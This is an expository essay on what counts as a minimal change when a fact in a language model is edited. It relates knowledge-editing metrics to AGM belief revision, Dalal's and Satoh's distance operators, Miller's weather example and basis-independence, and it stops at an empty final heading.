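# What counts as the smallest change when a fact in a language model is edited

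## Editing a fact in a language model and the idea of minimal change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a prompt, such as a question or the opening words of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation and builds its answer from likely ones. The facts it learned in training are stored somewhere in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of those facts were wrong to begin with, and others go out of date. Knowledge editing means altering a trained model, usually by changing some of its parameters, so that it gives a new answer to a factual question without being retrained from scratch.

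Someone editing a fact in a language model wants to leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, except where the new fact requires other changes. It often does, because facts are related. If the editor changes a woman's birthplace to another country, her nationality probably has to change too. The editor can therefore aim for the smallest change that accommodates the new fact, but this requires a way to compare the sizes of changes. Logicians and philosophers have worked on that problem since the 1980s under the name of belief revision. Some of their best-known measures count the basic propositions on which the old and new states differ, so the result depends on which propositions count as basic, and there is no agreed list of these for a neural network.

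### What an edit is and how researchers score it

Most work on editing treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of Beyoncé (subject), latest album (relation) and *Cowboy Carter* (object). The editor picks a prompt that expresses the triple, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and adjusts the parameters until the model gives the new answer instead of the old one. A few dozen steps of further training on that one prompt are often enough. The edit only replaces one string of words with another, and anything else people want from it is defined by how they score the result.

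Model edits are usually scored on three measures. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model now gives the new answer. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the edited model is asked who is president of Mexico and scores if it answers "Claudia Sheinbaum". Generalization, which some papers call generality, measures whether the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers as it did before. *ROSE* (2026) uses the same three measures for models that take images as well as text.

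Locality measures whether an edited model still gives the answers it gave before, regardless of whether they are true. A model that named the wrong capital of Australia before the edit and still names it afterwards scores perfectly, as does a model that nobody has edited. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, include the unedited case in their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. The unedited model has a locality of 100 and a reliability of 0.87 (both in per cent). After 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF, an existing method that retrains a small part of the network, reliability is 99.77 but locality is only 1.87, so nearly all the edits succeed while almost everything the benchmark checks around them changes. Their own method has a reliability of 99.70 and raises locality to 44.75, but generalization drops from 55.83 to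 47.37.

### Worlds, atoms and revision

Hase and colleagues describe model editing as belief revision, an older field with more precise vocabulary. The field's dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines a belief set as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, and describes three operations on it. Contraction removes a sentence, along with whatever else must go so that the sentence no longer follows. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Revision adds a sentence and, if it contradicts the old beliefs, removes enough of them to restore consistency. The standard way to revise by a sentence is to contract by its negation and then expand by the sentence itself.

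The same operations can be described in terms of worlds. The description starts with a finite set of atoms, which are propositions treated as basic, and builds all other propositions from them using "and", "or" and "not". A world assigns true or false to every atom, so two atoms give four worlds and ten give 1,024. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all its sentences are true, so the more someone believes, the fewer worlds remain. If new information is true in some of those worlds, revision keeps them and drops the rest. If it is true in none of them, revision in the model Adam Grove proposed in 1988 selects the nearest worlds where it is true, so the result depends on how nearness is defined.

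### Ana and Ben

Suppose that Ana and Ben are each citizens of exactly one country, and that for each of them the country is either Portugal or Brazil. Let x be "Ana is Portuguese", y "Ben is Portuguese" and c "Ana and Ben are compatriots". Then c holds exactly when x and y agree, and there are four worlds:

| World | x | y | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Portuguese | true | true | true |
| Ana Portuguese, Ben Brazilian | true | false | false |
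| Ana Brazilian, Ben Portuguese | false | true | false |
| Both Brazilian | false | false | true |

A language model believes x, y and c, which puts it in the first row. "Believes" here means that it gives the matching answers. Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is another of the open problems that Hase and colleagues list. An editor now makes x false, which rules out the first two rows. Since Ana is now Brazilian, Ben is either Portuguese or her compatriot, so y and c cannot both stay true. Finding the smallest change therefore means deciding whether losing y or losing c is the smaller loss.

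Whether to give up c or y after the edit to Ana's citizenship depends on which one is a by-product of the other facts. If Ana's and Ben's citizenships are separate facts, their being compatriots seems to be the by-product, so c should go. But if the training text said that Ana and Ben play for the same national team, news about Ana's passport is also news about Ben's, and y is the by-product. The format of subject, relation and object doesn't settle the choice, since "Ana, compatriot of, Ben" is as good a triple as "Ben, citizen of, Portugal". Logic doesn't settle it either, because any two of the three propositions define the third.

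The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this form, in which two people, Abe and Bob, believe the same things about a vote on steel subsidies. Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support the proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the proposal, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it. Both are reasonable. They differ in which of their beliefs are basic and which are derived, and a full list of what they believe doesn't show that difference. Abe and Bob could presumably tell us which of their beliefs are basic, but for a language model someone would have to find out, if the model has such a distinction at all.

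Hase and colleagues call the general difficulty the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, an editor teaches a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country. The structure is the same as in the Ana and Ben example, except that the edit changes c instead of x. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such cases by asking which possible world most resembles the actual one, but Hase and colleagues object that for many edits nobody can say which world that is. They see no way to determine what probability the edited model should give to "American" after "Obama's nationality is". Many edits that merely deny a known truth leave a similar choice. For example, an edit to the effect that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where he or she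 lives instead.

The same paper also shows that the choice can be settled by specifying which facts depend on which. Hase and colleagues trained a small model (83 million parameters) on an artificial corpus in which they had set these dependencies themselves. For instance, a person's place of education made some occupations more likely. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory, then computed what an ideal reasoner would conclude from each edit. When an edit should have changed a dependent fact about the same person, the edited language model gave the right answer only 1% of the time, while its accuracy on other people barely changed. The edit was small when measured by the number of answers it disturbed, but too small by the Bayesian standard. That standard was available only because the researchers had decided the dependencies in advance, and a similar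 list would also settle the case of Ana and Ben.

### Does belief revision theory follow its own maxim?

Belief revision theorists have said from the start that a revision should change as little as possible, and the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) still counts this maxim among the AGM model's central ideas. Rott (2000) argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that theorists, himself included, repeated the maxim while building theories that don't satisfy it.

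Rott's main argument starts from the most obvious way of comparing two revisions, which is to list the beliefs that each adds to or removes from the old belief set. If one list is a proper part of the other, the revision with the shorter list is the smaller change. Rott proves that this never happens when the new information contradicts the old beliefs. In the example of Ana and Ben, one revision keeps the belief that Ben is Portuguese, while a forgetful one contains the belief that Ana is Brazilian and none about Ben. The first looks more conservative, but each list includes a change that the other lacks. The forgetful revision loses the old belief "Ana or Ben is Portuguese", which the first retains. The first adds "Ana is Brazilian and Ben is Portuguese", which is new to the model and absent from the forgetful revision. The general proof finds such a pair of changes using any sentence that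 one revision accepts and the other doesn't.

Counting the beliefs that change doesn't identify a smallest change here either. Two atoms yield sixteen propositions, if logically equivalent sentences count as one, and the model believes eight of them before the edit. Keeping y loses four beliefs and gains four, as does keeping c. The forgetful revision loses six and gains two. All three make eight changes, so one can come out smallest only if we count some propositions and ignore others.

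On a second version of the maxim, the agent should give up its least entrenched beliefs, meaning those it would surrender most readily. Rott's counterexample to this version can be put in terms of Ana and Ben. Suppose "Ben is Portuguese" is less entrenched than "if Ben is Portuguese, so is Ana". Together they imply that Ana is Portuguese, so when she turns out to be Brazilian instead, the agent has to give up one of them. By the maxim it should give up the first, but the standard AGM construction keeps the first and drops the second. This happens because the agent also believes "if Ana is Brazilian, Ben is Portuguese", which is more entrenched than either and, together with the news about Ana, implies that Ben is Portuguese.

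Defenders can answer that every well-behaved AGM revision is equivalent to a move to the nearest worlds, and so does involve minimization. Rott replies that the mathematics provides an ordering of worlds but does not determine what the ordering means; one could technically reverse it and speak of the farthest worlds. He also points out that the AGM postulates for revision do not constrain how much an agent must preserve when new information contradicts old beliefs. They allow even the forgetful revision, which hardly anyone would recommend. This seems to settle the case of Ana and Ben, since the theory permits keeping y, keeping c or dropping both. Rott is only describing what existing theories do, however, and takes no position on whether people ought to be conservative about their beliefs.

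### Two kinds of independence

Extensionality, one of the AGM postulates for belief revision, seems to rule out any dependence on how one describes the situation. It requires that logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, describes this as the irrelevance of syntax. For example, an editor who enters "Ana is not Portuguese" must get the same result as one who enters "it is false that Ana is Portuguese".

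This is independence of syntax, and it holds the atoms fixed. Independence of the basis, the chosen set of atoms, is a stronger requirement. The Ana and Ben example has several possible bases. We can take x and y as atoms and define c as true exactly when they agree, or take x and c as atoms and define y as true exactly when those two agree. The two bases are equivalent because each can define the other, and both describe the same four worlds. A revision is independent of the basis if it gives the same result whichever equivalent basis we use.

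In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind warn against confusing the two properties. They find that satisfying the rationality postulates doesn't guarantee even the most basic non-trivial form of the second property. Heyninck, Booth and colleagues (2025) also test the two properties separately in *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference*, which is about the related field of reasoning with rules of thumb.

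The exact definition of language independence comes from Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*. Their example is two computer programs, either of which may or may not have internet access. One can describe the situation by stating whether each program is online, or by stating whether the first is online and whether an odd firewall setting is letting exactly one of them through. This has the same structure as the example of Ana and Ben, with the firewall setting in place of "not compatriots". A translation φ pairs each world of one description with a world of the other. A revision operator ∘ is language independent if φ(K) ∘ φ(A) = φ(K ∘ A) for every such φ, where K is the old state of belief and A is the new information. This means that translating and then revising gives the same result as revising and then translating.

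Several well-known operators pass this test. They start from a ranking of worlds by plausibility and use only each world's position in the ranking and whether the new sentence is true in that world. Their results don't depend on the choice of atoms, but someone has to supply the ranking. Dalal's operator fails the test because it builds its own ranking by counting the atoms on which worlds differ.

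## Dalal's and Satoh's measures: counting the basic propositions that differ

Most methods of revising beliefs need someone to say in advance which worlds are more plausible or which beliefs matter more. Bienvenu, Herzig and Qi observe in *Prime Implicate-based Belief Revision Operators* that when every belief or every world counts the same, these methods become the forgetful revision, which gives up all the old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. Very few operators avoid this and also give results that don't depend on how the beliefs are written. Mukesh Dalal proposed the best known of them in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (1988), and Ken Satoh proposed another the same year. Both compare worlds atom by atom, so they need only a list of atoms besides the old beliefs and the new information.

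### Dalal's operator

Dalal wrote about knowledge bases, computer systems that store information about a domain and answer questions about it. Minimal change is one of the paper's six principles. Dalal acknowledges that it may be defined in several ways and chooses a definition in which the smallest change to a world is a change in the truth value of a single atom, or basic proposition. All atoms count equally because Dalal did not want to favour any of them.

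Let K be the old beliefs and A the new information, and call a world "believed" if K is true in it. The operator then works as follows:

1. Start with the set of believed worlds.
2. If A is true in at least one world of the set, keep the worlds where it is true and stop.
3. Otherwise, add every world that differs on exactly one atom from a world already in the set, and go back to step 2.

After k rounds the set contains every world within Hamming distance k of a believed world. The procedure therefore has a shorter description. Write Diff(w, v) for the set of atoms on which the worlds w and v differ, and |Diff(w, v)| for the number of atoms in it. The distance of a world v from the old beliefs is

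d(K, v) = the smallest |Diff(w, v)| for any believed world w,

and the revision keeps those worlds of A for which d(K, v) is smallest.

Suppose a knowledge base contains "a and b" and then receives the information that a and b are not both true. One round adds the world where only a is true and the world where only b is true. Both fit the new information, so the revised knowledge base says that exactly one of the two is true. Dalal compares this with four earlier proposals, which all return only the new information and so allow a and b both to be false. Two of the four would give Dalal's answer if the knowledge base stored a and b as separate sentences instead of one. Dalal objects that such a small difference in syntax shouldn't change the result, and the new operator gives the same result either way.

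We can also carry out a round without listing worlds, by forgetting the value of one atom and leaving open which one. Forgetting a in "a and b" leaves b, and forgetting b leaves a, so one round turns "a and b" into "a or b". Forgetting an atom keeps only the information expressed by the other atoms, so the result depends on what those atoms are.

### Satoh's operator

One of Dalal's applications is diagnosing a faulty device. Each atom represents the claim that a particular component works normally, and an observation shows that these claims cannot all be true. Suppose the observation could be explained either by a fault in component b or by simultaneous faults in c, d and e. Dalal's operator selects only the fault in b, because it changes one atom instead of three. Under Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis, published in 1987, both explanations would qualify. Neither set of faults contains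 the other, so each is minimal in the sense that it includes no unnecessary fault.

Satoh's operator applies this second standard to revision. It lists the set Diff(w, v) for every pair of a believed world w and a world v in which A is true, then removes every set that properly contains another set on the list. The revision keeps each world v for which Diff(w, v) is still on the list for at least one believed world w.

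If a set has the fewest atoms of any on the list, it can't properly contain another set on the list, so Satoh's operator keeps every world that Dalal's keeps. It may also keep others, in which case the agent ends up with fewer beliefs. That loss seems reasonable, because the agent doesn't have to decide that one fault in b is a smaller change than three faults elsewhere.

### Which postulates they satisfy

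In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates for beliefs that a single formula can express. Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig (2025), in *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5*, give the six postulates in formal notation. With K ∘ A for the result of revising K by A, they amount to this:

- R1: K ∘ A implies A.
- R2: If A is consistent with K, then K ∘ A is simply "K and A".
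- R3: If A is consistent, so is K ∘ A.
- R4: Replacing K or A by a logically equivalent formula makes no difference to the result.
- R5: Every world of K ∘ A in which B is true is also a world of K ∘ (A and B).
- R6: If there is at least one such world, K ∘ (A and B) has no others.

The last two concern what happens when the agent learns something more specific. If the agent's conclusions from A don't rule out B, learning "A and B" should have the same effect as learning A and then adding B.

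Dalal's operator satisfies all six. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, explains why, using a theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon. An operator satisfies all six exactly when it selects the lowest worlds in a ranking where any two worlds are comparable and the worlds at the bottom are exactly the believed ones. Dalal's distances give such a ranking because they are whole numbers, so any two are comparable, and only believed worlds are at distance 0.

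Satoh's operator satisfies R1 to R5. The first four follow directly from the definition, and R5 holds because a differing set that is minimal among the worlds of A remains minimal when some of those worlds drop out. R6 can fail. Suppose an agent believes that it is hot, rainy and windy, with the atoms h, r and w, and call weather that lacks these properties cold, dry and still. The agent now learns that the weather is in fact one of the following:

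- cold, rainy and windy, which differs on {h};
- hot, dry and still, which differs on {r, w};
- cold, dry and windy, which differs on {h, r}.

The set {h, r} contains {h}, so Satoh's operator drops the third description and keeps the first two. If the agent then learns that the first is wrong, only the second, "hot, dry and still", remains. But an agent who learned both things at once would have compared only the second and third descriptions. Neither {r, w} nor {h, r} contains the other, so the operator would have kept both, which violates R6.

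According to Bienvenu and colleagues, R6 requires any two worlds to be comparable, which comparison by inclusion can't guarantee. Katsuno and Mendelzon thought this requirement might be too strong in practice, and offered two weaker postulates to replace R6. R7 requires K ∘ A and K ∘ B to be the same if K ∘ A implies B and K ∘ B implies A. Satoh's operator always satisfies it. R8 requires any world in both K ∘ A and K ∘ B to be in K ∘ (A or B) as well. Satoh's operator satisfies R8 when there is only one believed world, but can violate it when there are more.

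Four atoms are enough for a violation. Suppose the agent believes that either a and b are true and c and d false, or the reverse. Let A be the statement that either none of the four is true or only d is, and let B be the statement that either none is true or only b is. Satoh's operator keeps the world where none is true when the agent learns A, and also when it learns B, but drops that world when the agent learns "A or B". That world differs from the two the agent believes possible by {a, b} and {c, d}. The first set is minimal under A and the second under B, but neither is minimal under "A or B", because the world where only b is true gives the smaller set {a} and the world where only d is true gives {c}.

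Dalal's operator does better on the postulates than Satoh's. Peppas, Williams and Antoniou (2024) say in *Revision Operators with Compact Representations* that, of the few well-known operators that come ready to use, only Dalal's satisfies all the AGM postulates. But none of the postulates mentions atoms. The closest is R4, which guarantees only that the result does not depend on syntax.

### Miller's weather as a revision problem

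The best-known demonstration that such counts depend on the basis comes from a different debate, about how close a false theory is to the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts, Pavel Tichý suggested in 1974 that one could count a theory's errors on basic matters of fact, and used hot, rainy and windy as his example. David Miller objected that the count depends on the choice of basic facts. He defined two further weather conditions:

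- m ("minnesotan"): hot if and only if rainy;
- a ("arizonan"): hot if and only if windy.

The weather is minnesotan when it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. The atoms h, m and a describe the same eight worlds as h, r and w, since anyone who knows whether it is hot and whether it is minnesotan can work out whether it is rainy. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, all three atoms in each set are true. The table shows how each world differs from this world.

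| World | Differing atoms among h, r, w | Distance | Differing atoms among h, m, a | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | w | 1 | a | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | r | 1 | m | 1 |
| Hot, dry, still | r, w | 2 | m, a | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | h | 1 | h, m, a | 3 |
| Cold, rainy, still | h, w | 2 | h, m | 2 |
| Cold, dry, windy | h, r | 2 | h, a | 2 |
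| Cold, dry, still | h, r, w | 3 | h | 1 |

In Miller's example, the number of errors can change between bases only for cold worlds. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy has one error in the first basis and three in the second. "Cold, dry and windy" has two in both, and "cold, dry and still" has three in the first and one in the second. In hot weather, m is true exactly when r is, and a is true exactly when w is, so the two bases give the same distance. In cold weather, m is true exactly when r is false, and a is true exactly when w is false, so a distance of d in one basis becomes 4 − d in the other.

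For Miller, the first row was the truth and the others were rival theories. If the first row is instead what an agent believes, the same table gives the distances to compare in a revision. Suppose the agent learns that the weather is either cold, rainy and windy or cold, dry and still. In the basis h, r, w, these worlds are at distances 1 and 3 from the first row, so Dalal's operator selects the first world. Satoh's does too, because the set of propositions that differ is {h} for the first world, which is contained in {h, r, w} for the second. In the basis h, m, a, the distances are 3 and 1 and the containment is reversed, so both operators select the second world.

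The same thing happens with less contrived news, such as that it isn't hot. All four cold worlds are then candidates, but the two with only rain or only wind are never the closest under either set of atoms. With h, r, w as atoms, the agent goes on believing that it is rainy and windy, but with h, m, a it concludes that it is dry and still. This is Ana and Ben's situation with one more atom.

Whether Satoh's operator keeps both worlds or selects one also depends on the basis, even though the operator doesn't compare differing sets when neither contains the other. This happens if the agent instead learns that the weather is either cold, rainy and windy or hot, dry and still. In the basis h, r, w, the differing sets are {h} and {r, w}. Dalal's operator selects the first world because it differs in one atom rather than two, while Satoh's keeps both. In the basis h, m, a, the sets are {h, m, a}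 and {m, a}, so both operators select the second world.

Peppas and colleagues' two refinements of these operators don't help here either. They criticise Dalal for assuming, without saying so, that all atoms have equal epistemic value, and they let the user rank the atoms by importance. But their operators still count the differing atoms first and use the ranking only to break ties. Neither of the two inputs produces a tie in either basis, so no ranking changes the result. A ranking would matter when choosing between, say, "hot, rainy and still" and "hot, dry and windy", because each is one atom away from the agent's beliefs.

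Bienvenu and colleagues count beliefs instead of differing atoms. They reduce the old beliefs to prime implicates, the logically strongest consequences that can be written as a string of atoms or negated atoms joined by "or". One of their two operators keeps as many prime implicates as possible, and the other uses set inclusion to compare the sets that could be kept. But when the agent's beliefs leave only one possible world, the prime implicates are just the atoms and negated atoms true in that world. The first operator then gives the same result as Dalal's and the second the same result as Satoh's, so they reverse when Dalal's and Satoh's do.

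### The two bases are symmetrical

The obvious complaint is that "minnesotan" is an artificial notion, assembled from two real ones with an "if and only if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this fails as a logical objection. Someone who starts with h, m and a can define the other two conditions in exactly the same way:

- r: hot if and only if minnesotan;
- w: hot if and only if arizonan.

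To a speaker of that language, rain is the artificial notion. The definitions are correct because applying "hot if and only if" twice gives back the original proposition, so if m is true exactly when h and r agree, then r is true exactly when h and m agree.

The bases match in every other logical respect. Each has three atoms, all eight combinations of truth values are possible, and the agent believes all three atoms. The first input also has the form "not h, and the other two atoms are either both true or both false" in both bases. Yet both operators give rain and wind with one basis and dry, still weather with the other.

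Dalal came close to asking for protection against this. The paper suggests, as one form of fairness, that a revision must not depend on how propositions are named. If someone swaps the words "rainy" and "windy" throughout, the result should be the old result with the words swapped. This condition has the same form as the definition of language independence, and Dalal's operator satisfies it for renamings, which replace atoms with atoms. The operator doesn't satisfy it when a translation replaces the atom r with a compound such as "h if and only if m". But the choice of basis determines whether a proposition counts as an atom or a compound, so fairness between names doesn't help justify that choice.

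Philosophers who defend hot, rainy and windy therefore appeal to something outside logic, such as the idea that only some terms pick out genuine properties. That is plausible for weather in general, but the second basis can still give the better revision. As in the example of Ana and Ben as teammates, where the monsoon brings heat, rain and wind together, a forecaster who hears that it isn't hot should also stop expecting rain, whether or not "minnesotan" is a natural category.

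Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues show how an agent could hold the connection between heat and rain as a separate belief. In ordinary propositional logic, believing "rainy" and "hot" is equivalent to believing "rainy" and "if rainy, then hot", so R4 requires the same revision for both. The modal logic S5 adds an operator for necessity, so it can express that rain must come with heat. Under their revision method, an agent who believes only that it is rainy and hot, and then learns that it isn't hot, still believes that it is rainy. If the agent also believes in the necessary connection, it stops believing that it is rainy. Their method still measures the distance between worlds by counting the atoms that differ, and someone has to supply the connection, as Hase and colleagues did for their artificial corpus.

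## What remains when no choice of basic propositions is preferred

Dalal's and Satoh's operators can give different results in equivalent bases, and there is no logical reason to prefer one basis to another. We could therefore require a measure of change that gives the same result in every basis. The only distance between worlds that meets this requirement is the drastic distance, which is 0 between a world and itself and 1 between any two different worlds. Revising by this distance produces the forgetful revision.

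### Why only the drastic distance survives

Take n atoms, and so 2ⁿ worlds. The proof has three steps.

1. Every permutation of the worlds comes from a translation. A permutation π sends each world w to a world π(w), and never sends two worlds to the same place. For each old atom p, let the new atom p′ be the proposition that is true in w exactly when p is true in π(w). The old language can always express this proposition, because there are finitely many worlds and we can join descriptions of the right ones with "or". In the new atoms, w has the description that π(w) had in the old ones. Each combination of truth values still describes exactly one world, so the two bases are equivalent.
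2. Some permutation carries any pair of different worlds to any other such pair. To carry w and v to w′ and v′, send w to w′ and v to v′, then match the remaining worlds in any order.
3. Suppose we compute a distance from the descriptions of two worlds, and it comes out the same in every basis. By the first two steps, there is a basis in which w and v have the descriptions that w′ and v′ have in the old one. The distance from w to v therefore equals the distance from w′ to v′. This holds for all pairs, so any two different worlds are equally far apart. Calling that distance 1 gives the drastic distance.

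Miller's redefinition of the weather is one such permutation. It leaves the hot worlds in place and swaps the cold ones in pairs. The proof doesn't assume that the distance from w to v equals the distance from v to w, or that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It therefore also covers most of the looser distances that *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999) uses to define revision operators, specifically those where only the distance from a world to itself is 0.

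Revision depends only on the order of distances, but letting the numbers vary between bases while their order stays the same doesn't help. Suppose w and v are closer together than w′ and v′, and let π be a permutation of the worlds that carries the first pair to the second. If every translation preserves the order, applying π to both pairs gives a third pair that is farther apart than the second, then a fourth that is farther apart than the third, and so on. But there are finitely many worlds, so repeating π eventually returns each one to its starting place, and the first pair would have to be farther apart than itself.

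Averaging the distances over all bases fails too. Only three bases for Ana and Ben's four worlds give different distances, because reordering or negating atoms doesn't change the Hamming distance. The table gives each world's Hamming distance from the one where both are Portuguese.

| World | Atoms x, y | Atoms x, c | Atoms y, c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Portuguese, Ben Brazilian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
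| Ana Brazilian, Ben Portuguese | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Both Brazilian | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

When the model learns that Ana is Brazilian, only the last two rows remain. The first basis keeps Ben Portuguese, and the second makes him Brazilian. The third gives a tie, which leaves his citizenship open. The average also gives a tie. With three atoms there are 840 different Hamming distances, and their average is 12/7 for every pair of different worlds.

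A version of the proof applies to operators that don't use distances. Suppose the old beliefs K and the new information A have no world in common. Some translations permute the worlds of A among themselves and leave all others in place. They change neither K nor A, so a language-independent operator must return a set of worlds that they don't change either. R1 requires this set to lie within A and R3 requires it to contain at least one world, so it must be all of A. R2 fixes the result when K and A are compatible. The forgetful revision is therefore the only language-independent operator that satisfies these three postulates.

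This result doesn't apply to operators that receive a ranking of worlds from outside, because the ranking is translated along with the beliefs. A distance can also avoid the result if it doesn't come from the descriptions of the worlds. Lehmann and colleagues mention one based on the probability that an agent would wrongly believe itself to be in one world when it is in another. That probability depends on how good the agent's tests are, not on which atoms we use to describe the worlds. The distance may be asymmetric, since a test can be reliable when a proposition is true and unreliable when it is false.

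### What the forgetful revision loses

Schwind and Inoue (2015) explain in *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* that the forgetful revision appears in the 1985 paper that founded the AGM model, where it is called full meet revision. In their example, an agent believes p and q and disbelieves r, then learns that r is true. Dalal's operator keeps p and q, while the forgetful revision keeps neither.

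When Ana turns out to be Brazilian, the only old belief that survives, apart from logical truths, is "if Ana is Portuguese, so is Ben". The news implies this belief because, in propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the model also had beliefs about the capital of Australia, the forgetful revision would discard those as well.

The drastic distance also doesn't help us compare edits that someone has already made. If we describe the model with one world before the edit and one world after, the edit has size 1 whether it changes one fact or thousands, and size 0 only if it changes nothing.

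### Tests that allow fewer translations

Requiring an operator to give equivalent results under every translation may be too strict. Marquis and Schwind test operators against several restricted families of translations. They find that operators based on Hamming distance pass the most basic non-trivial test, which some rational operators fail, but are less robust than operators based on the drastic distance. Their study also covers belief merging, which combines the beliefs of several sources. The 2014 journal version adds belief update, where the old beliefs may have been right and the world has changed since.

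Dalal's operator gives the same results after a translation exactly when the translation only renames atoms, negates them, or does both. Negation, as when "Ana is Brazilian" replaces "Ana is Portuguese", doesn't change the number of atoms on which two worlds differ. Every other translation changes some Hamming distance. To see this, suppose a translation preserves all of them. We can then negate atoms until the world where every atom is true is back in its old place, and rename atoms until the same holds for each world where exactly one atom is false. This puts every other world back too, because its distances from these worlds determine which atoms are false in it. An atom p is false in a world exactly when that world is closer to the one where only p is false than to the one where every atom is true. The original translation must therefore have consisted of renamings and negations.

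If a translation changes some distance, it also changes the result of some revision. An agent who believes that one particular world is the actual one, and then learns that the actual world is one of two others, will move to the closer of the two, or keep both if they are tied. The results of these revisions therefore determine the order of distances from each world. As a result, only 8 of the 24 translations for two atoms, and 48 of the 40,320 for three, leave Dalal's operator unchanged. The same translations leave Satoh's operator unchanged.

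An operator can satisfy all six postulates and still not be language-independent. Suppose a model's beliefs include that Ana and Ben are both Portuguese, and we revise them with the information that at least one isn't. An operator that ranks Ben's citizenship above Ana's will give the result that only Ana is not Portuguese. Swapping the names changes neither the old beliefs nor the new information, so by R4 the result must stay the same. But a language-independent operator would have to swap the names in the result too, making Ben the only one who is not Portuguese. Peppas and colleagues' operators fail in this way whenever the user ranks one atom above another. That seems harmless, since the user ranked them on purpose.

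An operator can also fail by revising different belief sets according to different rules. R5 and R6 constrain how it revises the same beliefs in response to different news, but no postulate relates its revisions of different beliefs. It may therefore follow Dalal when the initial belief is that only Ana is Portuguese, and discard all earlier beliefs when the initial belief is that only Ben is. Lehmann and colleagues call this a lack of "glue" between the rankings for different belief sets, and add postulates that hold exactly when a single distance produces all the rankings. Schwind and Inoue know of no fully rational operator of interest in the literature that doesn't come from a distance, so this second kind of failure is mostly theoretical.

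Some restricted families of translations allow a distance other than Hamming's. Suppose each world lists several properties for each person, and a translation may redefine a person's properties only in terms of that same person's properties. The number of people whose description changes is then the same in every basis. This restriction rules out c as an atom, since c concerns both Ana and Ben, and the smallest change leaves Ben Portuguese. But it also assumes that facts about different people are independent, which is wrong if Ana and Ben play for the same national team.

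### Getting any ranking out of Dalal's rule

Dalal's rule also constrains very little if we may add atoms. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams ask in *Modelling Belief-Revision Functions at Extended Languages* whether a richer language would allow the rule to reproduce other AGM operators. Adding atoms isn't enough by itself, because if every combination of old and new atoms remains possible, Dalal's ranking of the larger set of worlds reduces to his ranking of the old ones.

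The result changes if we admit only one combination for each old world. Dalal's rule can then produce any ranking of the old worlds that puts the believed ones at the bottom. One extra atom is enough for both of the paper's examples, which we can restate in terms of Ana and Ben. If the extra atom is true exactly when x is, Ana's citizenship counts twice. Starting from the world where both are Portuguese, changing Ben's citizenship changes one atom, changing Ana's changes two, and changing both changes three. With x and y alone, changing Ben's citizenship would tie with changing Ana's.

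In the other example, the extra atom is true exactly when x and y agree, so it is our proposition c. Any two of the four worlds differ on exactly two of x, y and c, so Dalal's rule gives the same ranking as the drastic distance. It doesn't seem unreasonable to count Ana's citizenship, Ben's citizenship and their being compatriots as equally important facts, and someone who does so ends up with the forgetful revision.

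For n old atoms, Aravanis and colleagues show that 2ⁿ − 3 + n extra atoms are always enough, which is 3 for two atoms and 1,031 for ten. They present this as good news because software built for Dalal's rule might then handle any revision policy. But they choose the admitted worlds separately for each belief set, and this choice contains all the information that the ranking provided. Anyone free to choose the worlds can get any result that the AGM postulates allow.

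### Are some properties basic in themselves?

One reply to Miller is that some properties are basic whatever language we speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Armstrong, who left it to developed science to identify them. Our best guess at them would then be the basic terms of our best physical theory. But until we know which properties are basic, we can't estimate how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If the atoms are h, r and w, "cold, rainy and windy" has one error fewer than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the weather is. If the atoms are h, m and a, it has one error more when the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy.

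The encyclopedia suggests there might be evidence about which properties are basic, such as whether they enter into causal relations. We could then assign each candidate basis a probability and average the distances over bases again, this time weighting them by these probabilities. Equal weights make all distances the same, so any difference in size between two changes must come from evidence that favors some bases over others.

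Physics won't provide that evidence for Ana and Ben, because neither citizenship nor being compatriots is likely to appear in a fundamental theory. Causal relations are more promising, since they would show whether the two citizenships have separate causes or a common one. But once we know this, we can work out what should happen to Ben's citizenship without counting basic propositions.

### Do the two languages express the same propositions?

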